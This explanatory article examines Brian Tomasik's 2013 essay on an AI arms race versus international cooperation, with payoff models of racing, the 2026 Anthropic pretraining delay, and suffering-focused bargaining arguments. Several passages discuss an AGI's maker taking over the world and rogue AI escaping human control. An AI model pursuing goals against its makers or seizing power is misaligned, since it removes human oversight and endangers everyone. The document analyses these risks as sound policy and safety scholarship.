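# Brian Tomasik's "International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race" and its suffering-focused case

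## The essay and the argument it makes

*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) is a short essay by Brian Tomasik, an American writer on ethics, about the danger of an AI arms race, in which competitors, mainly states, hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before their rivals do. AGI is AI with human-level or greater ability across most kinds of thinking. Tomasik argued that hostility between countries would make AGI more dangerous, and that altruists comparing charities should therefore count it in a charity's favour if its work helps countries cooperate.

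### Tomasik, his institute and the versions of the essay

Tomasik writes about animals, ethics and the far future from the standpoint of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. One of these views is negative utilitarianism, which holds that an act is good in so far as it reduces total suffering. Tomasik's version concentrates on extreme suffering. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he first put his essays online in June 2006 and named the collection "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008. The EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* credits him with making the first explicit case for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and says he perhaps did more than anyone else to establish the field of wild animal welfare.

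From 2009 to 2013 Tomasik also worked as a software engineer at Microsoft, on Bing's search results. He left in October 2013 to concentrate on research, and the arms-race essay is among the first things he wrote afterwards. Earlier that year he had helped to start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank that his short autobiography, *Brian Tomasik*, describes as exploring "crucial considerations for reducing suffering in the long-run future". An old version of the institute's mission statement, *Our Mission* (2016), lists global cooperation and AI safety among its policy subjects, so the essay fitted its work. In March 2020 the institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name seemed confusing and too grandiose for such a small group, and that its strategy now centred on "s-risks". Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence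 as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe these as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

Tomasik dated the essay 5 December 2013. It appeared on the institute's website and on LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers took an early interest in AI risk. (The oldest archived copy of the institute's site is from April 2014, so the December date for that version relies on Tomasik's dateline.) Tomasik worried that talking about a race might help start one, which would make the essay an information hazard (a risk that arises from spreading true information), so he asked for advice in two private conversations before posting it.

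Tomasik last revised the essay on 29 February 2016. The earlier LessWrong version, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, has the same basic structure. In it, the American military confiscates the first AGI project from "Google or Goldman Sachs", which the final text changes to "Google or Facebook". The final text also cites the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the US government can make technical breakthroughs when it tries. It adds a remark by Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that governments will probably commit more resources than private companies once they take the technology seriously, and a comment on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Three sections, on robots, nanotechnology and the prospects for arms control, also seem to be later additions. They make the essay broader and somewhat more pessimistic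 without changing its argument.

Tomasik's 2013 essay brought to donors a worry that others had mostly already raised. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) had discussed how controlling intelligent software would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong added that an AI race may be winner-take-all, while an accident would threaten everyone. Two months before Tomasik's essay, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the worry into a mathematical model.

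### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

People who write about arms races often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that states A and B can each develop AGI carefully or race for it. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Higher is better, and A's payoff comes first.

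| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races either way. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Repeated play makes cooperation easier because a state that cheats can lose its rival's cooperation later. With these payoffs, cheating on a careful rival gains one point once. If the rival responds by racing in every later round, the cheater loses one point each time, and the expected loss exceeds the gain as long as each round has a better than even chance of leading to another. Tomasik drew on this in the LessWrong comments, where he wrote that many real situations are repeated dilemmas, for example when a country moves ahead with its AI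 research faster than it had agreed to. He also thought that an international body could arrange side payments to discourage defection, and that a more internationalist outlook could change the payoffs until the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

The more each side minds losing, the stronger the temptation. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity and measure it on a scale from 0, where a team does not care who builds safe AGI first, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. Tomasik similarly says that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in having the race.

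The choice of game is open to dispute. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only for fear that the other will. If they are right, both 4s in the table would drop below 3, and a state that could trust its rival to be careful would have no reason to race.

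### The argument, premise by premise

Tomasik does not number his steps. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. Governments will probably control the first AGI. AGI would be a matter of national security, and Tomasik thinks that only very naive militaries would let private research on it continue indefinitely. He lists three ways in which private developers might escape a takeover. AI might improve so suddenly that nobody sees it coming, the developers might stay hidden for long enough, or they might move to a country where no one could seize their work. His confidence is moderate: "a decent chance" in the summary, "reasonably likely" in the body, with the fallback that a government might at least partner closely with Google.

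2. Whoever builds AGI first can take over the world. Tomasik gives this one sentence and no argument. Shulman and Armstrong had supplied one: an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors, could speed up research so much that a rival only months behind on the calendar would be many generations of technology behind. The leader might then be able to disarm even a nuclear power safely. A LessWrong reader objected that pioneers usually lose to bigger competitors who come later. Tomasik answered that human-level AGI could run very fast, and could probably use that speed to stay in the lead.

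3. Hostility between countries brings risk-taking, hostile aims and errors of judgment. A team that fears losing will skimp on safety. A government that sees an enemy is more inclined to use AGI as a weapon, and less inclined to let it serve the enemy's people. Tomasik's example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In a cold war, Tomasik expects, Americans would balk at including the Chinese. A pure CEV might come to count Chinese values anyway, since its American starting group would grow more enlightened along the way, but he thinks that something cruder, closer to ordinary democracy, is much more likely. As for errors of judgment, governments may botch the job because they do not realise the risks, and time pressure makes that worse. He leaves one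 effect open. Bostrom had pointed out that rival teams would not share insights about safety. They would not share insights about capability either, Tomasik replies, so secrecy also slows the race.

4. People can increase cooperation. Tomasik's suggestions include a stronger UN, better treaties, better ways of verifying that the other side is keeping them, and in the long run some form of global governance. Others are more diffuse, such as trade, democracy and less nationalism. He also wants better scholarship on what causes arms races.

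5. So charities' effects on cooperation should count when donors compare them. Tomasik speaks here of "flow-through effects", the indirect consequences of a charity's work beyond those it aims at. A charity with no interest in AI at all could earn some credit this way if its work happened to improve relations between countries.

In the last step, Tomasik makes only a weak claim, that cooperation "could be an important factor to consider". A factor that is moderately likely to matter can deserve consideration when the stakes are as large as he thinks they are. The steps do not establish how much weight cooperation should get.

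### How much the essay recommends

Tomasik was cautious about how much priority this work should get. He wrote for effective altruists, people who try to find out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, and he reminded them that many others were already working toward world peace, so they shouldn't expect easy wins. Still, parts of the field looked neglected to him, and projects like nuclear nonproliferation seemed underfunded even compared with charities that fight poverty.

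Tomasik suspected, however, that direct research like that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had higher expected value than work on cooperation. MIRI is a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, and at the time it mostly published formal mathematics on subjects such as logic and provability. Tomasik recommended cooperation, as the more mainstream cause, chiefly to donors who did not want to fund MIRI. He also wondered whether GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, might study global cooperation for its own sake.

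He introduces this ranking with "I suspect" and offers no calculation to support it. The essay doesn't estimate what a donation could achieve or recommend a particular charity. His later writing is consistent with the ranking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he scored possible projects by their value to people who want to reduce suffering. He gave 4 out of 10 to work on controlling AI and 2 to promoting cooperation on AI values. That second score covers cooperation on whose values an AI should serve, which is narrower than peace between states.

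### One clause about suffering

The essay has surprisingly little to do with suffering, given its author and publisher. Someone who cares only about human survival could accept all five steps of the argument, and so could a patriot who thinks an arms race is too risky.

Tomasik mentions reducing suffering once, in the section on prospects. He compares the AI race to business competition, which leaves companies worse off and consumers better off. A race to build a quick, hacky AI would likewise make human nations worse off, while perhaps making the unsafe AIs better off. If those AIs have preferences that matter morally, he says, the loss is smaller than it first appears. Even so, he sees "room to expand the pie, and reduce suffering, if everyone takes things more slowly". He doesn't explain why a slower pace would reduce suffering.

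Tomasik gives his reasons in other essays, where he uses "compromise" to mean a bargain in which parties with different values share control of the future instead of fighting for all of it. His example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* is a future controlled by two camps, animal welfarists and deep ecologists. The deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The idea already appears in the LessWrong comments. One reader thought that a CEV based on himself, a few friends and some trusted authorities would turn out much better than one based on a whole nation. Tomasik replied that everyone else would prefer their own friends too, and that the reason to include more people is compromise.

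He also distinguishes human-controlled AGI, which pursues goals its makers chose, from uncontrolled AGI, which pursues other goals against their wishes. He prefers these labels to "friendly AI" because they leave open who is in control. The people in control might be evil, and work on control would help them too. A safer AGI therefore won't necessarily cause less suffering, and anyone who argues for cooperation as a way to reduce suffering has to account for that.

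Suffering subroutines are parts of a larger computer system that might themselves suffer while doing its work. Tomasik first wrote *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* on 20 December 2013, fifteen days after the arms-race essay. In *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, he calls himself "very undecided" on whether they would deserve large or only trivial amounts of moral weight. But a civilisation on a cosmic scale might run enormous numbers of them, even if it were a paradise for its inhabitants.

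## Would governments race, and would a race make AI less safe?

Tomasik's case for cooperation starts from three claims: governments will probably control the first AGI, whoever builds it can take over the world, and hostility between countries makes AGI more dangerous. So far companies have been the ones building AI, although the US government has begun to intervene in what they release. Tomasik came to doubt the claim about takeover, and the claim about hostility has the best support.

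### Who builds AGI

In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Tomasik admits that the US government as a whole is slow and rather incompetent with computers. He bases his forecast on particular agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military research agency DARPA, and on past crash programmes like the Manhattan Project. He also thinks private developers would struggle to escape a government takeover, because better surveillance would expose hidden projects and other countries would probably act against a state that sheltered them, much as they try to suppress terrorism abroad.

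In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik later gave a 62% chance that a government builds the first human-level AGI, assuming humans build one at all, which leaves a 38% chance that someone else does. If a government builds it, he thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the US government, or 31% overall. He warns that most of his numbers are quick guesses.

Some early readers of the essay thought Tomasik had overrated governments. One suggested that governments might overlook AI until it was too late, since probably no official had the job of noticing it. Another pointed out that they had trouble building ordinary websites. Defenders answered that the NSA had led the world in cryptography and that governments can afford the best people. Skeptics replied that good engineers care about more than money, and that many would take $150,000 at Google over $200,000 from the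 government.

The objection about talent has held up better than the one about attention, because officials did notice AI but companies built it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even the NSA was using a private company's model. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos 5 as focused on cybersecurity, and the same outlet, Nextgov, had reported in June 2026 that parts of the NSA lost access to it during a supply-chain dispute involving Anthropic. The government might still be ahead in secret, as Tomasik allowed, but an agency with a better model of its own would have needed Anthropic's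 less.

The US government has used its power over AI companies mainly to stop things. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to its most powerful models over national security concerns. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions more than two weeks later, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). A gentler measure followed in September, when six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

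The US government knows about the leading developers and lets them continue, subject to a veto. This is closer to Tomasik's fallback, a government working closely with Google, than to a Manhattan Project. None of his three exceptions applies, because the developers are neither hiding nor in a safe haven, and their progress has not been so surprising that Washington missed it.

A takeover could still come later. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, and that the US government called winning the race imperative in its 2025 AI Action Plan.

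The evidence on China is older and points away from a state race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither public rhetoric nor visible investment showed China pursuing one. They thought no race to AGI was yet under way anywhere, because governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and developers let anyone download many of the leading models. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The evidence for a race among companies is therefore much stronger than the evidence for one directed by governments.

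### Two states or a dozen firms

Tomasik thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to a "Wild West race" among a dozen private developers. Two states can sign a treaty, and each can stop cooperating if the other cheats. With a dozen developers, 66 pairs need to trust each other instead of one. Retaliation is also harder to target, because if one developer cheats and the rest respond by speeding up, they also hurt those that kept their word. An early reader objected that governments have some frightening aims. That is a fair worry about what the winner would do with AGI, and it would remain even if the racers bargained well.

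If companies are racing instead of governments, they will find it harder to reach an agreement among themselves, but they are subject to government authority. Tomasik noted that a government might impose a moratorium on private development. It could bind every company in the country at once, whereas no authority has comparable power over states.

The number of serious competitors may also be smaller than a dozen. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress, and Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Agreeing in public is easy, though, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had already dissented. An American law that slowed every American company equally would still leave competition from China, the problem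 Tomasik started with.

### Could the winner take over the world?

Tomasik soon became less sure of his 2013 claim that the winner can take over the world. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, he recalled that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union. A country with the only superintelligence might hold back too. But AI should allow far more sophisticated surveillance and control than anyone had in the 1940s, so the leader might keep its monopoly without drastic measures. Or it might outcompete everyone else economically.

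The sentence from 2013 is about whether a leader could take over. Tomasik's change of mind about the speed of AI progress bears on that more directly than the nuclear example, which is about whether a leader would. In early 2014 a friend argued to him that limits on computing power would make AI advance slowly and spread through society. In his list of beliefs, Tomasik gives such a "soft takeoff" a probability of 70%, and gives 72% to a single power eventually controlling the Earth. So he still expected the competition to end with one power in charge, but that power could be an alliance of former rivals and need not be the team that finished first.

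Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, arguing that being slightly ahead may not provide a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. If AI improved through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a long lead, which rivals could shorten by training their own systems on a leading model's answers or by stealing the model. In 2025, AI companies were generally at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level 5 means being able to hold off the best state hackers. If copying and theft failed, a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the data centre. Turning better software into weapons that can win a war also takes time, because factories have to produce them.

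Shulman and Armstrong argued that an intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a long one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid change also makes developers more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no country holds the advantage. That outcome is worse for everybody, which weakens the reason for racing, but a government that trusts its own engineers may not be persuaded.

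They then revise the payoffs of the race. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a government gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers of haste, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because of the doubts about domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still weakly dominant. Racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back, and still beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races. A government that took its rival's choice as fixed would therefore never do worse by racing.

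The argument also depends on their claim that racing provokes the other side to race. They intend the payoffs only to rank the outcomes, but if we take the numbers at face value, restraint is better when racing makes the rival more than one and a half times as likely to race, say 35% instead of 20%. Such an increase seems plausible for a large national programme that would be hard to hide.

Governments act on their beliefs about whether AI would let one country dominate others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Even a false belief that a rival will dominate is dangerous, because a country that expects its rival to gain total power has a reason to attack before that happens.

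### Why competitors skimp on safety

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how competition could make developers careless. In their model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

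Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader should then choose a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues explain this only briefly, but the steps are simple:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to it, since that is the chance that its AI succeeds.
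2. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what a rival's success is worth.
3. The runner-up stays behind as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader picks the highest safety that meets this condition.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader raises its safety level to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50%.

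| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

Lower enmity helps a great deal, as Tomasik's argument requires, but the last row shows that a closer race can cancel the gain.

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. When no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, again capped at 1. If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams take every precaution, while a dozen teams choose a safety level of one sixth and the chance of disaster is 83%. This seems to support Tomasik's preference for two states over a dozen firms, but the comparison assumes that firms and states have the same enmity. Companies competing for customers may mind losing much less than hostile states do. If the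 firms' enmity were one sixth or less, all twelve would also take every precaution.

Information can also increase the danger. For the same two teams, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33% if each learns its own capability, and to 42% if both capabilities are public. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to give up caution to stay ahead. Inspections that build trust could therefore also make a race more dangerous by showing how close it is. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skimping on safety gains a lot. More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

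The percentages illustrate a mechanism and are no use as forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out refinements such as uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. In the model, the teams also cannot strike a deal, and safety always slows them down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned that last assumption in comments for *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. If customers reward careful companies, or if AI that works closely with people has to be safe to be useful, caution might help a team win. Amodei says something like this happens in hiring. By his account, many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practices. He is describing his own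 company's strategy, and he agrees that commercial competition also drives a "race to the bottom".

The model leaves out some of the harm done by speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace, safety researchers get half as long to work with AI systems at each level of ability. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful when a developer that finds it cannot stop without falling behind. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models to study. That may be true of technical work, but legislation and agreements between governments take time however good the models are.

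### Secrecy and whose values count

Tomasik left open whether secrecy between rivals does harm on balance, since it slows progress on capability as well as safety. But rivals probably cannot protect capability secrets as well as safety secrets. A thief who steals a model gets its abilities but may not get the tests and monitoring its makers built around it.

Rivals can also choose what to share. Amodei wants companies to publish their safety methods so that others can adopt them, and he welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such sharing can make AI safer without speeding it up much, and it is easier between competitors who are not enemies. So the secrecy that hostility causes looks harmful on balance, though nobody has measured how much secrecy slows a race.

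Hostility may also narrow the range of people whose interests an AI serves, as in Tomasik's example of Americans who leave the Chinese out of their CEV. An early reader replied that a correct CEV for only Americans or only Chinese people would turn out much better than a botched one. That is probably true, but the haste of a race also makes a botched AI more likely, whoever it is meant to serve.

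Exclusion can also make the race more dangerous. A country that expects its rival's AI to ignore its interests has an enmity close to 1. In the example above, with a lead of 0.2, increasing enmity from 0.4 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. A believable promise to respect the other side's interests would therefore make AI safer for both countries, including the one that gives it. This argument doesn't depend on CEV, which matters because Tomasik puts the chance that humanity's AGI will follow a design very close to CEV at 0.5%.

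### One company slows down

In November 2026 Anthropic provided a small test of whether a competitor can slow down alone. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's security and its alignment, which means getting it to act as its makers intend. He said no particular incident prompted the decision. More than 100 technical staff also moved from improving capabilities to projects such as alignment.

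Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. But Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks another of Amodei's measures could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland expects that keeping this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

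Anthropic did give up some speed without waiting for a deal, so the pressure to race is not absolute. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a leader can be somewhat cautious as long as it is ahead. But a company months ahead of some rivals loses very little from a delay of two or three days, so the episode is poor evidence that it would accept a delay that hurt it significantly.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so international coordination is probably necessary. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race, so even in his plan, how far American companies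 can slow down depends on China.

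## Why cooperation might reduce suffering

A safer AGI won't necessarily cause less suffering, so someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering needs a further argument for cooperation. Tomasik makes that argument across several companion essays, most of which he first wrote in 2013. He argues that developers in a hurry leave out protections for minds that might suffer. He also argues that people who care about those minds are a minority, so they can expect more from a bargain than from a fight for total control, and that war destroys the chance to bargain.

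### Developers in a hurry

The argument begins with Tomasik's claim, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), that wisdom and safety should advance faster than dangerous technology. A team that cuts corners to win a race is also less likely to include safeguards against suffering subroutines or scientific simulations containing creatures that can feel pain.

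In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) suggested that a superintelligence might simulate evolution on many types of planets to learn what kinds of aliens exist. These simulations might include wild animals, most of which die painfully soon after birth. AIs preparing for war might also simulate battles in detail.

Preventing such suffering can mean limiting the use of effective technology. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines a robotics company with a very effective training algorithm that makes the robots suffer. After a long legislative fight, the company is allowed to use the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. A company or an army that feared losing a race would have little patience with such a committee, so the first step is plausible.

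But extra time helps only if someone uses it to protect these minds. In 2014 Tomasik wrote that even most people who knew a lot about AI were not yet concerned about suffering subroutines. A careful team that had never thought about them would also leave them unprotected. He argues that more time could still help because societies have tended to grow wiser. He suggests that if people in the Middle Ages had rushed to the verge of AGI, they would have built it with worse institutions and less understanding than people had in later centuries. He admits that the trend toward wisdom could reverse, for instance in a new cold war. He also warns against a slowdown by thoughtful people alone, because less thoughtful people would then be more likely to win the race.

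### What a minority gains from a bargain

The second step of the argument starts from the weak position of suffering reducers. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik expects that someone will keep developing AI and colonising space whatever suffering reducers do, and that those who do so will end up with most of the power. Suffering reducers could fight them for "a very tiny chance of complete victory", or accept colonisation in exchange for safeguards and have a better chance of getting part of what they want.

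Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses a conflict between deep ecologists and animal welfarists to show where the gain from cooperation comes from. The ecologists want to preserve ecosystems, while the welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. In the example, each camp has a 50% chance of building the first AGI and imposing its values on the future. If total victory is worth 100 to a camp and total defeat 0, each can expect 50 from the race.

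Now suppose they make a deal. The welfarists remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species, and add lifelike robots and virtual wildlife that does not suffer. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each camp then gets 60 for certain, because each has given up what mattered least to it.

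The calculation also works when one side is weaker. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. Call the value of a deal to the welfarists A and its value to the ecologists D. For illustration, Tomasik assumes that the best available deals lie on the curve D = 100 − A²/100. Many points on this curve would leave both camps better off than fighting, so they need a way to choose. He uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

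1. The welfarists gain A − 20 compared with fighting, and the ecologists gain D − 80, which equals 20 − A²/100.
2. The product is (A − 20)(20 − A²/100). It peaks where its slope is zero, which gives 3A² − 40A − 2,000 = 0.
3. The positive solution is A = 33.3, and the curve then gives D = 88.9.

Tomasik found the peak by trying values in a table and put it at about 34 and 88. The same formula gives results for other balances of power:

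| Welfarists' chance of winning | Value of fighting (welfarists, ecologists) | Value of the deal (welfarists, ecologists) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50, 50 | 61, 63 |
| 20% | 20, 80 | 33, 89 |
| 1% | 1, 99 | 6, 99.6 |

The last row is closest to the position of suffering reducers today. In it, a camp with almost no chance of winning gets six times what it could expect from fighting, and its opponents also do slightly better than they would by fighting. This result depends on the shape of Tomasik's curve, in which the ecologists lose almost nothing from their first concessions. The real curve could have a similar shape if gentler algorithms need only slightly more resources than painful ones.

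The weak side still gets only 6 out of 100. Tomasik accepts that a bargain reflects power rather than fairness, so he would not settle too early on behalf of wild animals. He thinks the movement to help them could grow and bargain from a stronger position later.

### When bargaining fails

Tomasik names several cases in which a deal is impossible or worthless. Some agents have increasing returns to control, so they value the second half of the universe more than the first. His example is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With all the matter, M, this person could build a brain worth M². A 50% chance of getting everything is worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth M²/4, so the person prefers to fight. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

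Two sides with directly opposed values have nothing to trade, because whatever one gains the other loses. Values can also compete for the same resources without being opposites. If one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and neither minds risk, a guaranteed half of the universe is worth no more to either side than a 50% chance of winning all of it.

Rivals may also disagree about who would win. If the ecologists and the welfarists each believed they had a 70% chance of winning, each would demand at least 70. On Tomasik's curve, giving the welfarists 70 leaves the ecologists with 51, which is less than they would accept, so the two sides would fight. Secrecy makes such overconfidence more likely in an arms race, since neither side can see how advanced the other is.

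Enforcement is the most serious problem for a deal about AGI, because once one faction controls everything, nobody can make it keep its promises. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide up the future is before anyone launches the first probes to colonise space. The parties could take separate regions, or agree on what every probe should carry. But such a deal would last only if the AIs carrying it out kept the same goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard to ensure.

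### How war gets in the way

The third step comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). Tomasik looks at what led countries to develop nuclear weapons and finds that it was international conflict every time. The Second World War produced the Manhattan Project, which required more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. India's programme followed its conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed its 1971 war with India. War speeds up technology and leaves hostility that makes cooperation difficult.

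Nuclear weapons are useful mainly to governments with enemies, but companies have reasons to rush AI development even in peacetime. Peace would therefore remove only some of the haste. Peace matters more for bargaining, because governments at war are unlikely to trust each other to keep a deal about the whole future.

Tomasik then guesses at the stakes, without using a model. He says a future that begins with an AGI race could be worse than a slow and cautious one by "maybe 10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%". He puts the chance that our actions decide whether compromise succeeds at "definitely above 33%", and thinks a realistic figure would be higher. If a race makes the future 50% worse and the chance is 33%, the expected benefit of acting well is about 17% of all the suffering in the cautious future. With his lowest and highest figures for the harm of a race, the benefit would be about 3% and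 330%. The 33% figure is for what people do collectively, so it can't be used to estimate what one donor could achieve.

### Safer AI and the colonisation of space

Tomasik's own estimates pose the greatest difficulty for the argument. A cooperative humanity is more likely to keep control of its AI, and people who control advanced AI are likely to spread through space. Tomasik thinks it 72% likely that human-inspired colonisation, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents. He counts only suffering here, so happiness cannot offset it. One of his reasons is that life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured more could run vastly more minds. Unless very few of those minds suffered, total suffering would rise even if the civilisation rescued wild animals on other planets.

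However, losing control of AI would probably not prevent colonisation. Tomasik expects almost any sufficiently advanced AI to colonise space, whatever its goals, if only to build more computers and learn more. The choice is then between colonisation with and without human control, and he gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would cause less suffering than uncontrolled AGI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik compares the two using scores he calls "made-up", with negative numbers for suffering and positive numbers for suffering prevented.

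| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Simulations people want for their own sake | none | −100 |
| Ways to create more universe | −100 | −70 |
| Behaviour humans would find crazy or extreme | −10 | none |
| Sadists with computing power | none | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | none | −3.2 |
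| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Human empathy makes experiments less painful in this comparison. But humans are also more likely to want large numbers of conscious simulations, some of which could contain horrors, such as video games with monsters that feel pain when players kill them.

Rogue AI comes out ahead by about 18 points, but changing one assumption could shift the result by more than that. If the AI wanted to minimise something, such as cancer, it might try to shrink the universe. Tomasik would then replace the −100 with perhaps +50, bringing the rogue total to −60. He concludes that the comparison has "huge error bars" and needs much more study. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that a first guess may favour human-inspired AI, which doesn't match his scores. He also writes that controlled AI currently seems more likely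 good than bad. His estimate is only 52%, so he could easily lean either way in different parts of the essay.

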